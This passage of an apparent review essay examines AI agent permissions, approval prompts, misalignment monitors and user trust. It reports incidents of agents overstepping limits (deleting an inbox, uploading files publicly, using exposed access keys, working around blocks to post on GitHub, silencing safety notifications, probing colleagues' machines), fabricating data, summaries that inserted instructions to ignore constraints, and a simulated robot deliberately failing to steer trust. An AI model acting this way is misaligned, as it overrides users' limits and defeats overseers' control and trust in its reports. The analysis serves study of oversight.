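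Broad categories don't fully explain why people chose "ask". Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interrupting any requested work, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". In 22 cases, a participant answered "allow" to both examples in a category or "never" to both, but chose the matching rule in only 11 of them. Yan's second explanation is that people may know their preference but hesitate to commit to it for every future case. Choosing "ask" protects users from overreach only if they say no when the agent asks.

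Often she didn't. The next table shows how often participants approved each unrequested action when the assistant asked.

| Unrequested action | Approval | Review | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
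| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The policy group's approval rate could be higher even if writing rules changed nobody's mind, because the groups did not see the same prompts. The first two groups saw prompts for all seven actions, while people in the policy group saw a prompt only if their rule was "ask". Someone who never wants an assistant to read her messages would have denied the request in the approval group and lowered its approval rate. In the policy group she could choose "never", and her refusal would not appear in the table. The people who still saw that prompt were probably more willing to approve it, which could raise the group's approval rate.

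This selection effect probably doesn't explain the whole difference. At the approval group's rate of 40%, the policy group would have approved about 99 of its 245 unrequested actions if the assistant had asked about all of them. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 actions it did ask about, the approval rate would have been 50%, not 67%. So either the groups differed from the start, which is possible given the recruitment, or something about the policy design made people more permissive. They may have felt that writing a rule had already dealt with the risk. They also saw fewer prompts about harmless actions, which could have changed how they judged the others. Yan proposes experiments that vary the timing and wording of prompts and ask people for their reasons.

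Participants sometimes went against their own earlier answers. In 56 cases, a member of the policy group had said "never" to a similar example before the simulated day, later chose "ask" as the rule, and then received a prompt. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases. An agent that learned from those approvals would infer that they didn't mind the action, contrary to what their first answers suggested. They may have had a good reason to change their minds, or they may have been clicking through a simulation in which nothing was at stake.

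People in the approval group, who had no rules to rely on, approved two in five unrequested actions. Approval fatigue doesn't explain this, because they made only 18 decisions and finished in minutes, and fatigue takes many more decisions to develop. Users may approve an action because it seems helpful, without considering whether they asked for it.

Yan suggests that a permission screen should show which actions an "ask" rule would send to the user for approval, and how often. After the user approves several messages to the same person, the agent could propose a rule for that recipient alone and ask the user to confirm it. This would combine learning with rules and show the user what the agent had learned before it took effect. Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so it would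 again treat a user who is away from her screen as having agreed.

### Permission modes in current agents

Coding agents already combine rules with approvals. According to Yan's summary of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for particular tools, commands, file paths and web domains, and the application enforces them. Organisations can set such rules centrally. Claude Code's auto mode uses automated review to decide which actions can go ahead. OpenAI's Codex has a choice of approval modes, fixed policies, and a sandbox that restricts what the agent can reach on the computer, whatever actions the model attempts.

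A rule that the application enforces is much stronger than an instruction to the model. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction depended on the model following it, whereas a "deny" rule would have blocked the delete command.

These rules suit programmers, who know what a command or a file path does. Someone booking a trip thinks about consequences, such as spending money or publishing something, and may not recognise them in a tool's name. Yan therefore also built a program that sits between an agent and the outside tools it uses. The program has a language model label each tool by its consequences, then applies the user's plain-language rules. If several rules apply, it follows the strictest.

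The translation is not reliable enough to guarantee anything. In a test with 120 tools, many of them chosen because they were ambiguous or risky, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the first figure to 11% and raised the second to 7%. Half of the ten hardest tools received different labels when the model classified them repeatedly. Nor did the test include tools whose descriptions are deliberately misleading. "Never" in such a system therefore means "usually not", which is a long way from the zero probability in Electric Elves. (The experiment avoided this problem by using labels that Yan had checked by hand.)

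### What an agent may do and what the user asked for

Even a perfectly enforced rule covers only what an agent may do. A rule that lets the professor's agent spend money allows it to book the ride she asked for, but also to buy a lounge pass she didn't ask for. Buying the pass would be overreach even though no rule forbids it. She may also want the agent to check with her before it pays for the ride, even though she asked for the ride.

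More detailed rules would help with some of this. In Yan's scenario, the user asked the agent to message a roommate, a dinner host and a colleague, so a rule that allowed only messages to named people would have let those through and stopped the public post about the trip. But a $30 spending limit would have blocked the $35 ride she wanted and allowed the $25 lounge pass and $12 travel insurance she hadn't requested. A rule about spending can't capture the difference between these purchases, which depends on what she asked the agent to do that day.

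The model that reviewed actions in the experiment could compare them with the user's request, and it flagged all seven cases of overreach, along with three requested actions. But it could only pass them to the participants, who approved nearly half of the seven. The prompts described each action, including any cost or recipient, but did not mark which actions were unrequested. Adding that would be an easy change to test, since it would draw the user's attention to the fact that made these actions overreach.

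## Do current models keep to the limits they are given?

When the professor tells her agent never to cancel on a student, the instruction protects her only if software outside the model enforces it or the model follows it. Software can block the calendar's delete command, but it would probably let through an email suggesting that the student skip this week, which has the same effect. A model can recognise that the email amounts to a cancellation, but it may still send it.

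Software that checks one action at a time can also allow a series of actions whose combined result nobody would have approved. If it allows any purchase under $500, an agent with a budget of $4,000 can make ten purchases of $450 and overspend by $500. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a July post about a model that works alone for very long periods, describes this weakness.

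A separate monitor can look at the whole sequence of an agent's actions. OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring* describes one that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as destructive changes, and can stop the conversation. It runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so damage may occur before it intervenes. OpenAI also warns that it can miss problems and flag legitimate work. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes on 20 September that an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, had reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

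### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both admit that the models do not always follow them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) lets an agent act alone only within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data accessed), and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London. The model proposes to book flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and local transport within 24 hours, for at most $4,000, and asks her to confirm before it books anything.

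A scope like this can settle cases that a spending rule cannot. A $25 lounge pass would fit easily within the budget, but it isn't one of the bookings the user agreed to.

The agent must keep to the scope even if an action outside it "seems to be in the user's best interest", though it may ask for a wider one. Any agents it delegates to must keep to the same scope. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. The agent's authority therefore runs out if the user goes silent, whereas it grew under the time-out rule in the first Electric Elves design.

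Within the scope, the agent should keep side effects small and prefer reversible actions. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read, it should offer to archive the emails instead and show her the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. This resembles Horvitz's advice to do less when unsure, but here the user has said what she wants, so a counter-proposal might reasonably irritate her.

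OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the ban on out-of-scope actions remains and describes an example with vaguer instructions. A user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether she will pay the fee.

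The revision also loosened the rule on side effects. In the 2025 version, this rule had "root" authority, so no user or developer could override it. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly set aside. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets the change, but it fits the idea that these decisions belong to the user, provided she knows what she is waiving.

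Two other passages that thezvi discusses are about reserved decisions. The first says the model must not treat its prediction of a user's decision as a decision she has already made. The professor needs this rule because her agent could predict most of her cancellations. In the second, a user has told the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake, the model asks her to confirm and orders it if she does. Thezvi would let users set limits on themselves that are harder to override.

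In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it that way. If Claude notices other bugs, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It should also ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

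OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a model may argue with a user but should leave the decision to the user. They differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules don't cover every situation. It accepts that this makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate, and it favours rules where errors would be severe enough to make predictability and ease of evaluation critical. It also considers excessive caution a real drawback.

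Suppose the professor is on a plane when her agent learns of a reason to move a meeting it has no authority to move. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent must leave the meeting alone and ask for approval. Anthropic's approach gives the model more room to weigh the particular case, which might produce a better result in this instance. But if the agent moved the meeting, an auditor could easily show that it had broken OpenAI's rule and would find it much harder to show that it had judged badly.

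### Limits that a model misreads or forgets

Models can break limits because they have lost track of them. In its July post, OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer.

Long tasks cause this problem partly because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the work no longer fits, the model writes a summary and continues from it, and any restriction the summary omits may be lost. The summary may also add instructions the user never gave. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an unreleased research model that put unrelated instructions into 27 such summaries, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. Although this went beyond forgetting, it suggests that a user's limits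 shouldn't depend on summaries the model writes for itself. The *Model Spec* recommends recording the scope in a structured form that the platform can check. If the model can't edit that record and receives it again after every summary, it is much less likely to lose the limits.

A model can also read an instruction too broadly. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that in October an agent stopped notifications to OpenAI's security team, citing its instructions to send no messages about its task. If the agent misread the instruction, clearer wording might have prevented this. The user could also catch a misreading if the agent restated its limits before starting, as in the London example. Neither measure would help if the agent understood the instruction and used its wording as a pretext, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell which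 had happened.

### Permission that nobody gave

Other models seem to act as if anything nobody has ruled out is allowed. In another case from OpenAI's disclosures, which IT-Online also quotes, a user asked an unreleased model for the names and IDs of lakes larger than five million square metres. The model found the right answer by running code. But the instructions called for a browser citation, so it uploaded the file to the internet and cited that, without asking the user, who had no reason to expect it to publish anything. Publishing a list of lakes harms nobody, but a model that acts this way could also publish a file of student records.

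In a third case, a model was looking up earnings figures for a county in California. It searched public repositories for access keys that people had left exposed, and used one without authorisation. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the source.

A similar tendency contributed to OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* cites a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done, so a user who trusted its account might never learn that it had overstepped.

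Yet GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to stopping before a task is complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

More detailed limits would help only a little with this kind of failure, because no user can list everything she doesn't want. The agent has to treat missing permission as a reason to ask, at least before it does something that affects other people or is hard to undo. That will produce some needless questions, as the stronger prompts did for several coding agents in *Ambig-SWE*, but the risk of one needless question is worth taking before an upload to the public internet.

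### Limits that a model knows about

The best-documented case in OpenAI's July post involves a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed its model to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got past restrictions that should have blocked outside access, and posted its work publicly.

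The conflict between the two sets of instructions may explain why the model first tried GitHub. But under the *Model Spec*, text that a model reads while working has no authority unless the user or developer grants it some. The block was also a clear sign that the model should stop, but it spent about an hour finding a way past it. Earlier models were less persistent and gave up on the GitHub step when they could not get through. Their better record is therefore weak evidence that they respected the limit and a poor guide to what more capable models will do.

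OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. An agent should treat publishing as irreversible even when the website allows deletion.

In another case from the post, an automated check blocked a model that was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model carried on and told the user that it was working around the check. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a similar case from the September disclosures, in which agents working together shared files through a public hosting site although their task required them to use only local files.

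The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured how often this kind of thing happens in one setting. It ran OpenAI's models through simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the results:

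| Model | Runs with a completed, unsanctioned attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some tests, GPT-6 Astra continued with attacks after AISI had told it that anything not listed as in scope was out of bounds. Sometimes it identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning and still took it, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

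A model that gets round a limit it has already identified does not need a clearer explanation of that limit. Developers can train models not to do this, but users also need enforcement outside the model and a monitor that can stop the work when the model starts to get round a limit. If these measures are not good enough, the developer can decline to release the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

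### How often it happens in ordinary work

AISI's percentages are more credible than OpenAI's own because they come from outside the company, but they don't measure how often the professor's agent will overreach. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the models' awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of their behaviour. Cybersecurity exercises also give a model far more reason to attack software than managing a calendar does. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% is still worrying because it suggests that a newer model can be worse at keeping to its limits.

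OpenAI reported the individual incidents itself. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company cautions that these reports don't show how often its models misbehave and don't cover every known case. They also can't show that OpenAI's models are worse than its competitors', because a company that discloses more incidents will look worse than one that discloses fewer.

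Even a low rate of leaving scope can matter when an agent takes many actions. If a hypothetical agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its scope on each action, independent of the others, its chance of doing so at least once would be about 1% in a task of ten actions and about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) in a task of 500.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which the long-running model had misbehaved. This time, a monitor followed the whole run and could pause it. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but gives no figure. It also says it has seen no serious circumvention since it restored limited internal access.

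OpenAI judged all the actions that the safeguards missed to be low in severity. In one case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared and explored other machines, including some belonging to other employees, which it tried but failed to get into. OpenAI found no good reason for this. If the professor's agent tried to open a colleague's mailbox while looking for a missing file, she would probably call that overreach, whether or not it got in.

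## How do an agent's decisions raise or lower trust?

If the professor discovered that her agent had tried to open a colleague's mailbox, she would probably trust it less. Her trust would also depend on more ordinary things, such as how often it gets a meeting wrong, which meetings those are, and whether she can tell in advance what it will do. Much of the evidence on these reactions comes from studies of factory controls, forecasting and robots, and only some from studies of agents that send email.

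### How trust falls and recovers

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could use automatic controllers or work by hand. Lee and Moray tracked how the operators' trust changed when the system developed faults. They described the changes with a "trust transfer function", a time-series model in which trust depends partly on recent events and partly on the earlier level of trust.

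A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a model behaves. Suppose the professor's trust in her agent normally settles at 8 out of 10, each mistake lowers it by 2, and 40% of any gap closes each day:

trust today = 8 − 0.6 × (8 − trust yesterday) − 2 × (mistakes today)

After one mistake, the user's trust is 6 that day, then rises to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6 over the next three days, so it soon returns to normal. If the agent makes a mistake every other day, her trust never recovers and ends up moving between about 4.9 and 6.1. An agent that makes a mistake once every two weeks loses as much trust each time, but regains nearly all of it before the next one.

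Lee and Moray suggested that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on the operator's self-confidence as well as on trust. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, examined both factors in four experiments with a simulated plant. A user may therefore keep delegating to an agent she doesn't trust much because she thinks she would do the job even worse, or take work back from a good agent because she is confident in her own ability.

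Trust also affects which mistakes a user notices. In 1996, Muir and Moray reported that operators used automation they trusted and did the task manually when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. A mistake lowers trust only if somebody sees it, so a trusted agent can keep making mistakes for some time without losing trust.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

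When people do see the mistakes, they may overreact. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked, by percentile, among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers, a second saw the model's predictions and the answers, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Participants then chose whether to bet on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

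In the group that saw both sets of practice predictions, the model's were off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. Betting on the model would have earned the average participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions. Yet people in that group, even those who had seen the model outperform them, were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

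Participants also rated their confidence in both forecasters from 1 to 5:

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own predictions | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's predictions | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. The instructions had described the model as sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts", so an average error of 23 percentiles may have disappointed participants. But those who had seen both forecasters lost less confidence in themselves than in the model, when they should have lost at least as much.

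Most people who were equally confident in the model and in themselves still bet on themselves. They may have been giving up money to keep control, as participants did in the quiz experiment by Owens and colleagues. Control can't be the whole explanation, because in another of the five studies, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it.

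The effect also appeared when the model outperformed people by a much wider margin. Dietvorst and colleagues had people rank US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which participants were off by about eight ranks and the model by about four. They ran this study with 410 people, then repeated it with 1,036 because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Among people who had seen the model outperform them, the aversion was statistically significant only in the larger sample (p = 0.11 in the smaller one).

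Self-confidence mattered here as it did in the pasteurisation plant. In a study where everyone saw both forecasters, some participants earned money for any prediction within 20 percentiles, a much easier target than five. They had more confidence in themselves than participants under other payment rules (3.20 against 2.67) and about the same confidence in the model, and they chose the model less often. Users may therefore be least willing to delegate tasks they consider easy to an agent.

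Participants who had seen no predictions had more confidence in the model than in themselves, so these results do not show that people dislike algorithms in general. Participants in these studies also had to accept all of the model's predictions or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. The professor has more choice than participants in the first studies, since she can take back the donors' meetings and leave the seminars to her agent.

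### When a mistake happens, and to what

Research on robots provides some evidence about which mistakes damage trust most. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) showed 222 online participants videos of a robot arm clearing a table that held three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reached for an object, participants could let it continue or move the object themselves. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in the other it usually failed. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale before the task and after every object.

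Participants' trust rose gradually when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. Trust stayed level or dropped slightly when participants stepped in, since they learned nothing about what the robot could do. The more a participant trusted the robot, the further her trust fell after a failure.

Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures led to much lower trust than later ones. Both results can be true. A late failure may cause a steeper drop because there is more trust to lose, while an early one leaves the user with few good experiences to set against it and lowers her trust for more of the time they work together. A mistake about a donor would therefore probably do more harm in the agent's first week than later.

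### Predictability

A user can also lose confidence in an agent that has made no mistake. The Electric Elves group noticed that users were unsettled when an agent changed its behaviour because of something it had learned, even if the change might have been an improvement. Maes had expected users to work out how an agent decides as it gradually got better, but every improvement makes part of their understanding out of date.

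Users have a practical reason to be unsettled when an agent's mistakes change, even if there are fewer of them. Suppose a professor's agent handles 100 seminars a year, ten of which have guest speakers. It makes five mistakes, four of them involving guest speakers. She notices the pattern, checks those ten seminars and corrects the four mistakes, which leaves one. An update then cuts the agent's mistakes to three, spread evenly over all 100 seminars. If she still checks only the seminars with guest speakers, she will catch 0.3 mistakes on average and miss 2.7, compared with the one she missed before the update. She needs to know that mistakes are no longer concentrated in those seminars. Telling her only that the error rate has fallen would not help her much, and might make things worse.

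Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008), in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, interviewed test users of CALO, an assistant that adapted to its user, to find out what influenced their trust. They argue that as such agents become more complex and autonomous, it becomes more important for users to understand them. They expect few people to adopt an agent without trusting its actions and results. Interviews like these are good for discovering what bothers users, but they can't show how much each complaint changes what people delegate.

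It is also unclear how much predictability matters compared with doing the job well. The questionnaire Chen and colleagues used, developed by Bonnie Muir, measures several parts of trust separately. Predictability is whether a person can tell what the machine will do from moment to moment, dependability is whether she can count on it to do its job, and faith is whether she believes it will cope with similar situations in the future. Muir and Moray found that trust grew first from faith, then from dependability and only later from predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust best. Neither study found that predictability mattered most early on, when a user has seen too little of an agent to predict it.

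### Regret over an email that was good enough

Sometimes a user regrets that an agent went beyond what she would have authorised, even though she could have predicted the action and the agent performed it well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?*. They looked for it among 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech, most of whom had little experience with agents.

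The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, browse the web, read and write files, and send messages. Each student did the same five tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated several aspects of it from 1 to 5. The "ask first" column shows how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible? | Success | Trust | Ask first |
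|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

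Students wanted the agent to ask first far more on the email task than on any other, and they trusted it significantly less on that task than on every other except the schedule. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them. When Pochampally and colleagues asked what was most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 students mentioned this, and 18 wanted a preview. One wrote that sending without a check was risky, but that the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

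Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the regret came from the agent exceeding its authority, not from bad output. The students' comments support this better than the ratings do. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, 0.6 points below the schedule, so some of the lost trust may have come from disappointment with the result. The average rating doesn't show how many students were happy with the message and objected only to the agent sending it.

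The agent also probably didn't exceed its authority in the ordinary sense, because its task was to write an email and send it. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the message once it was written, but thought it should still have waited for a person to review it. The student seems to have wanted the final say without realising it until the email had gone. Users can apparently ask for an action and still expect to approve it first, so an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still cause regret.

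The schedule task produced a clearer case of overreach. OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight of the 20 students. Nobody had asked for a file, though it did no harm. Pochampally and colleagues compare the reaction to the confusion Sarter and Woods documented among pilots when cockpit automation took correct but unexpected actions. A line telling the students about the file would probably have been enough, but telling them about the email after it was sent would not have brought it back.

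Trust recovered straight after the email, when the internship task received the highest trust rating of all five tasks. Students seem to have judged the agent task by task, as calibrated trust requires, and to have trusted it again as soon as it went back to giving advice. They still had some caution about the agent as a whole. At the end, 18 of the 20 rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. But 15 had been worried about security and unintended actions before they started, so the email can't explain all of this caution.

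Twenty students are enough to show that the email was different, because the same students rated every task and the gap in "ask first" was very large, but they are too few to show how common most reactions are. Eight of the 20 were surprised by the file, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64% of similar students. All 20 made the same complaint, which gives an interval of 83% to 100%, but the question had invited them to name something risky.

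Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students reacted to the email task because it combined an irreversible action with an outside recipient, since checking the graded assignment had higher stakes and caused no such concern. But in that check the agent only named a file, and the student could verify it before submitting anything. The email was the only task in which the agent acted on the outside world, and it also differed from the submission check in its social consequences and its place in the sequence. Testing more students would not have separated these possible causes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell them apart, and propose an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently.

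Their main recommendation is that an agent show a preview and ask for confirmation before taking an action that is irreversible or visible to others. This would have satisfied these students, but it is less certain that it would have protected them, because people in Yan's experiment had this kind of check and still approved two in five of the actions they had never requested.

### A robot that plans for trust

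If decisions change trust, and trust determines what the user lets an agent do next, then an agent could take this into account when it plans. Chen and Nikolaidis's team first built a robot that did so in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), using the table with the bottles, can and wine glass. The team score depended on the object and on what happened to it:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
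|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planning method is a partially observable Markov decision process. It works like the one in Electric Elves, except that the planner cannot see part of the current situation and has to estimate it. The hidden part here is the person's trust, θ, on a scale from 1 to 7. After an event e, such as a success with a bottle, the model draws the new level of trust from a normal distribution with mean

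α_e × θ + β_e

The researchers estimated α and β for each kind of event from participants' ratings. A second part of the model predicts what the person will do. It converts her trust into a belief b, the probability she gives to the robot succeeding with this object. The chance that she lets it continue is then

P = S(b × r_success + (1 − b) × r_failure), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and the two r's are the scores in the table. For the wine glass, the expression in brackets is 12b − 9. If she thinks the robot has a 50% chance of managing the glass, she lets it try only about 5% of the time. At 75% she is equally likely to let it try or step in, and at 90% she lets it try 86% of the time. For a bottle, she lets it try at least half the time however little she trusts it, because nothing bad happens if it drops one.

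This is why the order matters. Suppose the person starts with b = 0.5 for the glass and three successful bottles would raise it to 0.9. If the robot never drops anything, reaching for the glass first earns 3 × 0.05, or about 0.14, while reaching for it after the bottles earns 3 × 0.86, or about 2.6. A planner that looks only at the next step reaches for the glass first because it carries the highest reward.

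The robot can also learn how much a person trusts it by reaching for an object and seeing whether she steps in. Suppose it starts by treating b = 0.5 and b = 0.9 as equally likely for the can of fish. A person with b = 0.5 would let it take the can 27% of the time, and a person with b = 0.9 would let it 80% of the time. If she lets it go ahead, the probability that she is the more trusting kind rises to 75%. If she steps in, it falls to 21%.

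The team tested the trust-aware planner against the short-sighted one with 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real robot. The robot always succeeded, though participants didn't know it would. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last, while the short-sighted robot moved the glass, then the can, then the bottles. Online, participants with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real robot, they never stepped in for the can and did so 71% less often for the glass. Scores were significantly higher with the trust-aware robot in both experiments.

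Average trust did not differ significantly between the trust-aware robot and the short-sighted one. A success raised trust more when it came early, so the short-sighted robot gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it move the glass at the start. The trust-aware robot still did better because it reached for the glass after trust had risen.

The experiments are good evidence for starting with low-risk work, but weaker evidence for estimating trust to choose that order. A robot with a fixed rule to take bottles first would probably have done about as well. Including trust only slightly improved the model's predictions of when people would step in (a log-likelihood of −153.4 instead of −156.4), even though it gave the model more adjustable parameters to fit the data. Estimating trust should be more useful where users start with very different levels of trust, or where the agent sometimes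 fails.

### Trust that the agent has not earned

Moving three bottles shows very little about whether a robot can carry a wine glass. This did no harm in the experiments because the robot was good at both. But a robot that was good with bottles and terrible with glasses could also earn permission to carry a glass by moving the bottles first. Similarly, an office agent could handle fifty seminars perfectly before it proposes to cancel on a donor. The professor's trust would then be high when a mistake would matter most, and if she is like Muir and Moray's operators, she would also be checking the agent's work less.

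In *Trust-Aware Decision Making*, Chen and colleagues describe a planner that maximises the team's score and raises trust only when that helps. When they gave a simulated robot a 90% chance of dropping a glass, the planner had the robot reach for the glass first, when the person was most likely to step in and save it.

They next allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The planner now started with the can to gauge the person's trust. If she stepped in, it went on to the glass, expecting her to step in again. If she let it continue, it deliberately dropped the bottles to lower her trust before reaching for the glass.

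Letting the robot try the glass has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, compared with zero if she steps in. Deliberately dropping three bottles loses at most 0.9, so it is worthwhile if it makes her at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass herself. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.36, while one that tried to maximize trust averaged −1.65.

This answers the objection for a robot that, as Chen and colleagues assume, accurately estimates how often it fails and has the same goal as its user. An agent that overestimates its own ability would use the same method to win trust it doesn't deserve, without any intent to deceive. The reward matters just as much. If a company earned money for each task its agent completed, and built the planner to maximise that income, the reward would favour raising trust beyond what the agent deserved and never favour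 lowering it.

Another weakness, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is the use of a single number for trust. This means that success with bottles also raises the estimate of how much the person trusts the robot with a glass. With a separate estimate for each kind of task, the robot would have to earn trust with glasses by handling glasses, or at least something breakable. A later planner, in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), considers the kind of incident the robot met, whether the robot coped, and whether the person took over. It still measures trust from 1 to 7 with Muir's questionnaire.

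The model also doesn't account for decisions that people want to keep. It treats a person stepping in as a sign of low trust, and it always scores a robot's success above a person's help. Someone who likes to carry her own wine glass would therefore look distrustful, and the planner would try to raise her trust. Similarly, if the professor insists on cancelling on students herself, her agent might do a run of easy jobs well and then try again to cancel for her. As with Horvitz's utilities, the designer could prevent this by giving her own decision a high enough score, but only if the designer knew that she wanted to keep it.

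No real person has watched this robot drop bottles on purpose, so nobody knows whether people would react as the simulation predicts. They might well be angry if they found out the drops were deliberate. Chen and colleagues made the robot arm fail on purpose because it could not speak, and they point out that human teammates use language to set expectations. An office agent can do the same by telling the professor that it often misjudges donors and that she should handle this one herself.

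## Does taking part in the decisions make trust better founded?

When an agent tells the professor to handle a donor herself, it involves her in the decision. Designers also involve users by letting them adjust a result, edit a plan or approve each step, often hoping to improve trust. Involvement could make the professor better at telling the agent's good decisions from its bad ones, or it could just make her more willing to use the agent, in which case her trust would rise whether or not the agent deserved it.

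### A little control makes people more willing

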